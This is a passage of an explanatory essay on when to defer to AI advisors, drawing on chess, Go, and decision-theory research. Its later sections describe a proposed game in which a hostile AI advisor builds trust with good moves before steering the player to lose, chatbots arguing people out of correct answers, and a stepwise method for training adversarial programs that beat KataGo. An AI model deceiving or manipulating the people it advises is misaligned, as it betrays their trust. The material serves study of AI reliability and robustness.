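An average also reveals little about rare events. Suppose an advisor has handled 300 cases without a disaster. If the cases are independent and each has probability p of disaster, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so at 95% confidence the disaster rate could still be as high as one in 100. More generally, the 95% upper limit after n trials without a disaster is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

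Even if a system made no dangerous recommendations in all 304 of Microsoft's cases, a hospital that used it for 20,000 patients a year couldn't rule out 200 dangerous recommendations annually. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 clean trials. A simulator can supply these cheaply, which is one of the best reasons to use one. But the resulting limit on the rate applies only within the simulator, which can't produce a kind of disaster its designers left out.

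A single score can also hide whether the system would give the same answer again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. The researchers grouped the questions into families of four close variants and ran them repeatedly.

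The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they succeeded at least once on every question family. But when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the one-success score and the consistent score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

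These figures probably exaggerate how unreliable models are on easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, and kept those on which a failure would seem most absurd. Their point about measurement still holds for other tests. If an advisor is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 54% chance of answering 20 questions without a mistake. A single-try score of 97% could therefore mislead a buyer who needs 20 correct answers in a row.

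Inconsistency also weakens the comparison with Meehl's formulas. Grove and Meehl counted a method as mechanical only if its predictions were exactly reproducible, and Dawes and colleagues thought this consistency was part of why formulas beat people. A chatbot that can answer the same question differently at different times lacks some of that advantage. It may still be more accurate than a person, but the older studies are weaker evidence of that.

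### Trusting an advisor with one decision or with all of them

Even when an AI advisor has a good record, a person still has to decide how much to delegate to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice mathematically. In its framework, the value of delegating depends on how accurate the advisor's beliefs are, how closely its aims match those of the person delegating, and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems open to it.

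Suppose first that the advisor has the same aims as the person and faces the same problems. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that the person should be willing to hand over every possible decision if and only if she *totally trusts* the advisor. If A(X) is the advisor's estimate of some quantity X, and E is the person's own expectation, total trust means that:

E[X | A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every X and every threshold t

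For example, whenever she learns that the advisor expects a bet to pay at least $10, she must also expect it to pay at least $10. This has to hold for every bet and every amount.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate total trust with a world that is in either state a or state b, which the person thinks equally likely. When the world is in state a, the advisor gives state a an 80% chance, and when it is in state b, the advisor gives state b a 90% chance. One bet wins a point in state a and loses a point in state b, and a second bet does the reverse. On her own, the person expects to gain nothing from either bet. The advisor expects 0.6 points from the first bet when the state is a, and 0.8 points from the second when it is b. It therefore picks the winning bet in both states, so delegating gains her a full point. Since the advisor favours state a only when it is the true state, an estimate of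 80% would make her certain of state a, and so surer than the advisor.

Total trust fails if we change the example slightly so that the advisor also favours a in state b, giving it a 60% chance. The person would turn down a bet that wins 1 point in a and loses 1.2 in b, because she expects to lose 0.1 points on average. The advisor would accept it in both states, so she would expect the same loss if she delegated. But the advisor would still be useful for a bet that wins 1 point in a and loses 2 in b, which it would accept only in a. One harmful bet is enough to rule out handing over every decision, but it isn't a reason to refuse the advisor's help with others.

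Handing over every decision requires even more when the advisor's aims may differ from the person's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, given a rich enough range of options, she must agree with the advisor's preferences between any two options once she knows what it believes and wants. If the advisor would prefer the first option and she would prefer the second, she shouldn't hand over a choice between just those two.

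A narrower range of decisions requires much less agreement. In another of the paper's examples, a person must accept or refuse a bet on rain. She thinks rain is 50% likely, and knows that the forecaster is far too cautious, because it always rains after a forecast of 60% and never after one of 40%. Whatever the odds, she does at least as well by letting the forecaster choose as by relying on her own guess. She would still disagree with some of its choices, and would do better if she could see its forecasts and interpret them herself. When its forecast is 60%, for example, the forecaster refuses to risk 90 cents to win 10 cents on rain, although she would know that the bet was certain to win.

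An advisor's aims don't have to match the client's perfectly for the advice to be worth following. People are often right to hire a financial advisor even though they would prefer to pay lower fees. Similarly, a hospital could accept an AI's advice on reading a certain kind of scan without trusting it to decide which patients get treatment.

The options available to an advisor can matter as much as its judgement. Herrmann and colleagues describe Alice and Bob, who have the same beliefs, aims and rule for deciding whether to open boxes that contain gains or losses. Alice has access to three boxes, and her average payoff under that rule is about 0.67. Bob has access to the same three and two more that always pay, which raises his average to 1.9. Alice should let Bob choose, even though his judgement is no better than hers.

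An AI's greater reach can also do harm. It may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, or bring about situations that people wouldn't have faced, such as high-stakes negotiations between machines. A benchmark can't measure any of this, because it gives every contestant the same problems. In use, delegating to an AI can change which problems arise, causing a distribution shift that didn't exist during testing.

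These results assume that the person and the advisor both have consistent beliefs and preferences and always maximise expected value. Herrmann and colleagues admit that neural networks often don't behave like this. They argue that this makes their negative result more worrying, because handing over everything would be risky even with an ideally rational advisor whose reasoning was easy to follow.

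### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own reasons once they have a better judge's answer. According to *preemptionism*, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, the authority's answer should replace a person's own reasons. Lange calls the version for machines AI preemptionism, which rests on the track-record argument. Lange defends the *total-evidence view*, on which people should weigh the AI's answer together with their own reasons.

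In the earlier example, the advisor is right 90% of the time and the person is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes on yes-or-no questions are independent, the advisor is right in about 95% of the cases in which they agree and 79% of those in which they disagree. A preemptionist would be 90% confident in both kinds of case. Someone who used all the evidence would give the same answers but would know which ones were less certain. If the next step is an operation, 79% confidence may be a good reason to order another test first.

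The example favours the total-evidence view partly because it assumes that people weigh the evidence correctly. Preemptionists can point to the research on clinicians and bail judges, who could combine their own knowledge with a formula or its equivalent but usually gained nothing by doing so. People can therefore do better by following a simple rule that ignores some evidence than by applying a better rule badly.

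Lange has two objections to preemptionism besides the risk that the authority has missed something a layperson knows. First, people can become trapped in a community that has taught them to trust the wrong authority, a problem that the philosopher Jennifer Lackey raised about human experts. Second, someone who gives up their own reasons may not get the authority's reasons in return. A doctor who accepts an AI's unexplained diagnosis sets aside her own reasoning about the patient without learning how the AI reached its conclusion.

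Lange thinks AI makes all three problems worse. A human expert may hesitate or contradict themselves, which warns others to be careful, but Lange argues that AI systems lack such signs of failure. This argument applies better to a program that returns only a label for an X-ray than to a modern chatbot, which can express doubt and explain its answer. But a chatbot's explanations don't always protect people from its errors. Jones and colleagues found that chatbots argued people out of correct answers.

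A preemptionist can accept much of this, since preemptionism applies only to an authority that people have good grounds to recognise. Three of Lange's four exceptions to deference, such as a question outside the advisor's field, weaken those grounds, so the two sides could often agree in practice. They differ most over the fourth, in which a person has a reason that probably isn't reflected in the AI's advice. This is the broken-leg case again, and whether people should act on such reasons depends on how well they can recognise them.

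Lange also argues that people who keep reasoning for themselves will keep the skills they need to notice when the AI fails. This is a reason for a hospital to preserve its doctors' judgement over many years, but it doesn't show that a doctor who disagrees with the AI today is likely to be right. A hospital could get the same benefit by asking doctors to write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, even if it expected them to follow the AI's afterwards. The notes would also show which doctors' disagreements were worth acting on.

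### Questions to ask of a record

- Were the test cases like the ones at hand, and how did the advisor do on each type?
- Did the human contestants have the information, tools and colleagues they would normally have?
- Were the correct answers real outcomes, or only what a simulator or a panel of experts produced?
- Which mistakes did the advisor make, what would they have cost, and were there enough trials to reveal rare ones?
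- Does it give the same answer when someone asks again or rewords the question?
- Is this the version that the testers used, and how many others did they try before reporting the best result?
- Could an opponent look for its weaknesses, or could the system have recognised that it was being tested?
- When people have overridden it in real use, how often were they right?

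## Chess: when the test and the task are the same

A chess engine, a program that rates and chooses chess moves, does well on most of these questions. The test and the task are both playing chess. The rules stay the same, every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and testers can run as many games as they want. If a record can ever justify deference, it should do so here. Chess players now largely defer to engines, but for some years after engines overtook human players, people who could overrule an engine did better than the engine alone.

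### From Deep Blue to the centaurs

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match. According to *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020), that more or less ended the famous contests between people and machines. Engines kept improving, and professionals began using them to prepare for games against other professionals. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. In 100 games against Stockfish, then the strongest engine, it won 28 and lost none.

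A person who loses to an engine may still be able to improve on its choices. Between 2005 and 2008, organisers held eight "freestyle" tournaments that people, engines and *centaurs* could enter. A centaur is a human and an engine that analyse each position together. In these events, the human had the final say. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs consistently took first place, although engines were already stronger than any human. The winners said it helped to know where their engine was weaker than they were.

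Shoresh and Loewenstein built simulated centaurs to find out how much such knowledge is worth. Each team paired Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a strong amateur, with a version of Leela, an engine that learned only by playing itself. When the two picked different moves, a third program, the "manager", chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

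When the two members were about equally strong, Maia alone averaged 0.40 points a game and Leela 0.35. With a strong version of Stockfish as manager, the team scored 0.50 at best, although Stockfish would have scored 0.94 choosing its own moves. A manager trained only on the results of the team's games did better, at 0.54. It was given the position but not the two suggested moves, so it had to learn which member to rely on in each kind of position. An idealised manager that could simulate the rest of the game scored 0.80.

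The gains shrank as Leela became stronger than Maia. In the two most unequal teams, neither practical manager improved on Leela alone, much as Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding people to a better AI usually doesn't help. The idealised manager still gained a good deal, so even a much weaker partner sometimes had the better move, but such moves were few and hard to recognise. The freestyle winners may have been good at recognising them while engines were only somewhat better than people, and had fewer to find as the gap grew.

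### Nearly every game is now a draw

Centaurs still compete in correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to use engines, and its world championship finals take two years or more.

| World championship final | Games finished | Draws | Games with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th (2002) | 136 | 78 | 58 |
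| 32nd (2020–2022) | 136 | 119 | 17, of which one player lost 13 |
| 33rd (2022–2025) | 136 | 126 | 10, all because one player died |
| 34th (2024–) | 54% by August 2026 | all | none |

The figures for the last two finals come from federation official Tani's 2025 and 2026 reports, both titled *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. The figures for the 17th final come from the standings in *17th Correspondence World Championship*.

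Ten players shared the 33rd title, and none of them won a game through play. Each had 15 draws and a win by default against Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who died during the event. Dronov had won the 29th final with three wins and 13 draws, according to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*. The champion of the 24th final had six wins, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*.

Even the count of 17 decisive games in the 32nd final overstates how often one player outplayed another. Steffen Bock lost 13 of them, and a commenter in a US Chess forum thread about the event who ran a couple of those losses through Stockfish found the final positions even. Without Bock's games, *32nd ICCF WC statistics* counts 116 draws and four wins.

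Organisers of correspondence chess tournaments now have trouble finding a winner. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) puts the draw rate in many tournaments at about 98% and describes a trial of a new tiebreaker, in which a player who finishes a drawn game with more material gets three points and the opponent gets one. One reader replied that correspondence chess had lost its purpose, since engines already play each other in their own championship.

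### What a champion thinks people add

The draws don't show whether that reader is right. If everyone copied their engine's moves, nearly all games would be draws, but the same could happen if everyone improved on their engine equally well. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final on a tiebreak among four players, takes the second view. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he writes that the best players "do not turn over the move making authority to their computers".

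Edwards says that a person contributes a plan. He chooses openings that lead to fixed pawn structures, where pieces can manoeuvre for a long time and engines rate many moves almost equally. He studies how grandmasters handled similar structures and decides where his pieces should end up. He also makes the engine re-analyse moves it has rejected.

His best example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12 Edwards moved a bishop to a square that both engines and strong players had rejected, because Black could apparently trap a knight a few moves later. Edwards saw that White could then sacrifice the bishop and win by force. Engine analysis showed the win only when he started it from the position just after the sacrifice. A player who always accepted the engine's first choice would never have played the bishop move.

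Edwards is gloomier in another article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). He places the Lobanov game in the "pre-neural net days", before engines began using neural networks to judge positions, and writes that everything has changed since. One of his two wins in the final came from a clerical error. In an interview, Carter's *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* (2023), he calls computers "miserable planners" and offers his game against Sergey Osipov in the final as proof. That game was a draw. Edwards had a four-step plan, but he thought the next step would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw.

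Hardware also explains some of what might look like human skill. Edwards runs two servers that can evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. He thinks Russian players did badly in a recent team event mainly because sanctions had cut them off from powerful computers.

Edwards says that people who believe they could draw with top players by running Stockfish on a laptop should prove it. The challenge is fair. Entering an engine in a final without human help, on hardware as good as everyone else's, would provide better evidence than any player's account of their own games. But even Edwards doesn't claim to know better than an engine that has examined the right position. In the Lobanov analysis, he disagreed with the engine about which positions to examine, so he chose them himself and then accepted the result.

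### Why an engine's record carries over

Chess avoids most of the problems that can make a test differ from real use. Both involve positions from chess games, which leaves little room for distribution shift. The opponent is trying to win in both. Mistakes also have the same consequence, since they can lose the game in either setting.

Chess also has unusually good ground truth. For positions with up to seven pieces, players can look up the correct result in tablebases, which computers compiled by working through every such position. Seventeen games in the 32nd final ended as tablebase draws. In more complicated positions nobody knows the correct result, but a player who doubts an engine's move can play on against the engine and will usually find out within minutes whether the move was good.

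A player who wants only the strongest move therefore has very good reason to take the engine's. The record doesn't rule out rare weaknesses that an opponent could search for, like those researchers later found in Go programs. The record also comes from games in which the engine chose every move, so someone who takes one move from an engine and then continues alone is using it for a different task.

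### Telling players the move, or only that it matters

*Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, the researchers' own summary in INSEAD Knowledge, describes a study of that second task. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games under three conditions. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments, which the researchers call an *action signal*. In others, it gave an *attention signal*, which marked such moments as important but left the player to find a move. In the rest, players had no help.

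Action signals improved the immediate move most, but players made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. Attention signals improved the immediate move less, but also improved later play. Among experts, they delivered more than 70% of the benefit of action signals. Weaker players gained less from them, presumably because knowing that a position is critical helps only someone who can work out what to do about it.

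The researchers call the drop after an action signal the "uncharted waters" effect, and think the advice interrupted players' reasoning and made them put in less effort. One participant admitted to getting lazy and trusting the signals "without calculating". Players may also struggle because the engine's move leads to a position that only an engine would handle well. Giving players a reason to keep thinking would address the loss of effort, but avoiding positions that are too hard for them requires recommending a different move.

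Despite the drop, these players did better with either kind of signal than with no help, so they were right to want the advice. The experiment gives little reason to withhold an accurate recommendation when only the next decision matters, but more reason to consider who will make the decisions after that.

Extra access to good answers also seems to have reduced how much students learned in a three-month study of chess clubs. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that students who could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they liked improved by 30%, while those who received only controlled, automatic help improved by 64%. Both groups got automatic alerts at critical positions. The first group could also ask to see the move, as *Research platform overview* explains.

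The timing of feedback may also matter. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) followed 3,000 people on the chess site Lichess who had played against its bots. Those who used an engine to analyse games they had lost to a bot later played more accurately against other people, while those who analysed their wins did not. Players chose which games to analyse, so the more determined ones may have studied their losses more, but the result fits the idea that feedback helps most when it corrects a mistake.

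All of these studies measure how much AI helps a person, which is a lower standard than the centaurs had to meet. A club player with occasional engine advice may play far better than before and still lose every game to the engine. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) reviewed 84 groups of recent chess studies in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* and warned that better human play doesn't by itself establish synergy, which requires a team to outperform both of its members.

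### Players who ignored a better judge

Chess players don't always take good advice. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, ran an experiment with 102 tournament players in Lebanon, using human advisers. Players looked at positions from past games and judged which side was ahead and by how much, choosing from four answers. They then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. One of each player's 40 answers, picked at random, paid $10 if it was correct.

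Every participant received advice from two people in turn. One was an International Master with a rating of 2,335, who had judged 75% of the positions correctly. The other was a casual player who had got 15% right, which is worse than guessing. Participants with a rating averaged 1,490. Under the standard rating formula, the master would be expected to take about 99% of the points against a player with that rating. About half the participants knew which adviser they were hearing from, and the rest knew only that either was equally likely.

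| | Before the master's advice | After it | If they had copied every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of players | 41.2% | 50.8% | 75% |
| Weaker half of players | 32.9% | 42.5% | 75% |

The weaker and stronger players both improved by 9.6 points, so the gap between them stayed the same. Copying the master would have closed it. When players knew that the advice came from the master and it contradicted their own answer, the weaker players kept their answer 46.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the stronger players. But ignoring the advice hurt the weaker players more because their own answers were worse.

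Some of this caution was reasonable. When participants didn't know which adviser was speaking, the advice was right 45% of the time on average, not much more often than the stronger players were on their own. Those who did know had only a rating to go on, which didn't show how often the master would be right about positions like these. A master who would almost never lose to them was still wrong about a quarter of the positions. But that error rate is too low to explain why so many kept their own answers. Participants were also no better at spotting good advice when they didn't know its source, so they couldn't have been relying on the quality of each answer.

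The players in the signals experiment seem to have accepted engine moves much more readily, but the tasks were too different to show that chess players trust machines over people. The Lebanese players had already committed to an answer when they received advice, and changing it meant admitting a mistake.

### The best move for someone else

An engine rates a move by assuming that both sides will then play the best moves it can calculate. A person who takes the advice has to find their own later moves, so even an engine with a sound record can give bad advice to someone who can't find them.

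Suppose that an engine recommends a sharp move that wins 90% of the time if the player follows it up correctly. Doing so requires four difficult replies, and this player has a 70% chance of finding each one. If the player misses any of them, the chance of winning falls to 20%. The chance of finding all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The player's overall chance of winning is therefore:

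0.24 × 90% + 0.76 × 20% ≈ 37%

A simpler move that wins 60% of the time is much better for this player, even though the engine correctly rates the sharp move as stronger. For a player who finds each reply 95% of the time, the sharp move is better because it wins about 77% of games. The two moves are equally good for a player who finds each reply about 87% of the time. The same recommendation can therefore be good advice for a master and bad advice for a club player, and neither player could tell which from the engine's record.

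Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimates how often players face lines they can't follow. Let Δ be the gap between the engine's ratings of the best and second-best moves, in hundredths of a pawn. In Barthelemy's model, the chance that a player picks the best move is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

Here Δ₀ measures how large a gap must be before the player reliably notices it. Barthelemy sets it at 100 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. When the best move is better by half a pawn, a beginner finds it 62% of the time, an intermediate player 73% and an expert 99%. To follow a whole line, the player must find each best move, including the opponent's, so the chances multiply and fall to 15%, 29% and 97% over four such moves.

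Barthelemy converts these chances into bits of *entropy*, where each extra bit halves the chance of following the line, and treats anything above four bits (a chance below one in 16) as too much for most people. In about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, lines of eight half-moves often exceeded this limit for beginners and intermediate players, whichever side was winning. Experts mostly had trouble when the position was close to even. About 64% of the positions were within one pawn of even, so an engine's assessment that White is slightly better would often be of little practical use.

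These results come from a model, and no beginners played the positions. The model assumes that players find a move more easily the more it matters. When two moves are almost equal, people often miss the better one but lose little. The dangerous case, as in the worked example, is a reply that people often miss and that loses them the game when they do. Barthelemy's formula makes such replies rare, so it probably overstates how often engine lines are useless and understates how often they are dangerous.

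*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) proposes a remedy. Its assistant uses a model trained on large numbers of human games to predict what a player will do after receiving advice, and chooses its recommendations with that in mind. The study with human players assumed that they would follow every recommendation exactly, which people often don't. In Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulated teams, the Stockfish manager had the problem this assistant is meant to fix. It evaluated each suggested move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, although Maia and Leela would. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is why making the manager stronger helped so little.

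Games between chess engines can show which program finds the best moves, but an advisor that adapts to its user needs a different test. To find out which program gives the best advice to players rated 1,500, researchers have to measure how well those players do after taking it.

### An advisor built to make the player lose

Everything so far assumes that the advisor is trying to help. Miller and colleagues proposed using chess to study what people should do when they can't be sure it is. They are concerned more broadly with *oracles*, powerful AI systems that people confine to answering questions but that could still do harm by answering deceptively.

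In the proposed game, a player receives advice from an AI that is far better at chess than either side. A random draw decides whether the AI is friendly or is trying to make the player lose. The player knows the odds but not the outcome, and the odds are bad enough that ignoring all the advice would be better than following all of it. The question is whether the player can do better still by following some of it.

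Following advice from a probable enemy can make sense when the player has little to lose. Miller and colleagues give the example of a prize behind one of N doors. A friendly advisor always points to the right door and a hostile one always points to a wrong door. Someone who guesses wins with probability 1/N, while someone who follows the advice wins whenever the advisor is friendly. With ten doors, following an advisor that has only an 11% chance of being friendly is better than guessing. A chess player in a nearly hopeless position is in a similar situation. In an even position, bad advice can do far more damage, so the player has to judge the suggested moves.

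A hostile advisor can't recommend obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It has to find moves that look good to a person but fail several turns later, which takes an understanding of how people see the board as well as great skill at chess. It may also have to give some good advice first, at the risk of helping the player into a position that is easy to win. A friendly advisor may have to suggest a weaker move that the player can recognise as sound, because the best move sometimes looks bizarre to people. Explaining its good intentions wouldn't solve this, since a hostile advisor could give the same explanation.

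Miller and colleagues suggested training the advisors, the advised player and the opponent as separate AI systems, then letting people take the player's role. To measure the effect of the advice, they would have the player choose a move before hearing it, then either keep that move or switch to one the advisor had proposed. They also suggested letting a friendly and a hostile advisor debate in front of the player. Members of the online forum LessWrong later tried a related game called deception chess, using human advisors, some of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose.

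A chess rating can't help the player in this game tell the friendly advisor from the hostile one. It measures how well a program plays when it is trying to win, so both advisors could have the same rating. Greater strength would make the friendly advisor more useful, but it would also make the hostile one more dangerous, because a stronger program can recommend moves whose flaws appear further ahead than the player can see.

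A record of good advice would be somewhat better evidence, but a hostile advisor can produce one too. If it plans to give a single bad move, on move 30, its first 29 can be the same as a friendly advisor's. The player can't tell from those moves which advisor they have, and a run of good moves may well make them more willing to accept the bad one, as a run of correct answers did for the students who talked to Jones and colleagues' chatbots. The player would do better to ask whether they can follow the reasons for a move far enough to see that it works. If the advisor sees much further ahead than the player, this will often mean turning down the best move on the board.

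## Go: a superhuman player with exploitable weaknesses

Go programs have most of the advantages that make a chess engine's record easy to trust. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lee and other experts had expected him to win all five. Go programs have since become far stronger than any human. Yet researchers have built a program that beats one of the strongest Go programs nearly every time, even though it loses to amateurs.

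### Learning from a machine that doesn't explain

The first strong Go program that professionals could use themselves, Leela, came out in February 2017. To measure its effect, Choi and colleagues examined 750,990 moves from 25,033 professional games played between 2015 and 2019. They used an AI to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning, compared with the AI's own choice. Before Leela, the average move lowered that chance by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards, the average loss fell by 0.756 points, or about 30%.

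Players improved most early in the game, and young players gained more than older ones. Serious errors, which lose at least 10 points, fell by 0.15 to 0.50 per game, and the worst mistake in a game shrank by 4 to 7 points.

Professionals can't consult an engine during a game, so they must have learned something from it beforehand. But an AI also judged the moves, so a player who had memorised the openings it rated highly would score better early in the game without understanding them. The fall in serious errors is better evidence that players' own judgement improved.

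Players did copy openings. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They looked at *joseki*, the standard sequences played in the corners of the board, and defined each pattern by its first eight moves. One pattern had almost never appeared before Leela's release, but it soon became the most popular and made up 18.7% of all patterns played. The combined share of the four most common patterns rose from 8–13% in earlier years to 37%.

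The researchers also measured concentration as the chance that two patterns picked at random are the same, which they calculated by squaring each pattern's share and adding the results. It rose from about 0.5% to 5%, equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

The strongest players converged most. By 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. According to the researchers, an AI can show that a pattern is better but not why, so only a very good player can work out the reasons and find the right moves afterwards.

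*How AI changed the way Go players think*, Digital Watch's summary of a February 2026 MIT Technology Review article (*AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*), reports that professionals train every day with programs like KataGo and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, plays the AI's choice more than 37% of the time. Fanatical Futurist (2026) adds that players try to replicate the AI's moves even when its thinking "remains mysterious to them", and that competing professionally without AI is now essentially impossible. Some players think this has drained the game of creativity, while others still see room for invention.

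A commenter on the LessWrong post *how go players disempower themselves to ai* similarly complains that engines are so strong that they make worse partners than people for playing and reviewing games. Copying the AI's moves still makes sense for a professional who wants to beat other professionals, but if the AI misevaluates a popular opening, most of the world's best players may now share its mistake.

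### How a weak program beats KataGo

KataGo first appeared in 2019, and many professionals use it to practise and to analyse their games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose it as a target because it was the strongest Go program available to the public. Their method has three main steps:

1. Keep the target fixed. The attackers use a finished copy of KataGo that no longer learns. They can see how it evaluates any position, but not the internal numbers that produce the evaluation.
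2. Train a new program by having it play against this copy. It learns only from its own moves, and it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It therefore learns to beat this particular opponent, not to play Go well in general.
3. Make the target harder. Training starts against an old, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the attacker wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger version or one that searches further ahead.

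The first attacker made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then changed KataGo so that it couldn't lose this way, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program and got a different attack. The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. That estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

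KataGo lost less often when it searched more before each move, but the attacker still won most games. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

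People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used similar attacks against several other leading Go programs.

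### Average strength and worst-case strength

A playing record measures average strength, which depends on who the opponents were. Let w(o) be a program's chance of beating opponent o, and let D be the mix of opponents in its record:

Average strength = E[w(o)], with o drawn from D

Worst-case strength = the lowest value of w(o) for any possible opponent

Suppose a program wins 99% of games against ordinary opponents but only 3% against those who know a certain trick. If one opponent in 1,000 knows the trick, the program wins 98.9% of its games, and its record looks almost perfect. Its win rate would fall to 3% if every opponent learned the trick.

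KataGo's record before 2022 was misleading in this way. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness. More games against the same kinds of opponents might never have revealed them. A rating couldn't have described them either, because it places every player on a single scale, which can't represent the fact that KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker.

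Testing with more games doesn't solve the problem if the opponent stays the same. By the rule of three, 1,000 games without a loss to the first attacker would put the repaired KataGo's rate of losing below about 0.3%, but only against that attacker. The second attacker won all 1,048 of its games against the repaired program when KataGo didn't look ahead.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions based on the ring attack. By May 2023 the original attacker had stopped winning, but after more training the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

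In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the second, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a *vision transformer*, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was causing the problem. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

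| Defence | KataGo's or the new program's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on known attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, the same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
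| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The 91% result came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then stop it from capturing a stone in return. The attacker behind the 81% result needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

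The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack, and the drop from 81% to 4% shows that looking further ahead can defeat some attacks. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any single, unchanging attack takes little compute. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, although finding each new attack is slow. These results are from 2024, so current versions of KataGo may be harder to beat. To show this, a developer would have to train new attackers against the current version, because a version that beats the old attackers may still lose to new ones.

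### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, which meant he had two black stones on the board before KataGo made its first move in each game. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, left out this advantage.

In each game, Shin had five hours, followed by 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Separate reports give these time limits for the first game (DoNews' *申真谞受让两子不敌KataGo，首局245手投子*), the second (羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026)) and the third (观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026)). According to 羊城晚报, KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

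- Game 1, 17 July: KataGo opened in an unusual way, and Shin resigned after 245 moves.
- Game 2, 19 July: Shin chose a long opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points, though he said afterwards that at one stage he had thought he was losing.
- Game 3, 21 July: Shin avoided complicated fighting and won by 11.5 points.

羊城晚报 valued the handicap at about 17 points, while 观察者网 put Shin's lead at the start of the last game at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99%. He therefore finished both of his wins with a smaller lead than he started with. The match gives no reason to think he would beat KataGo on equal terms.

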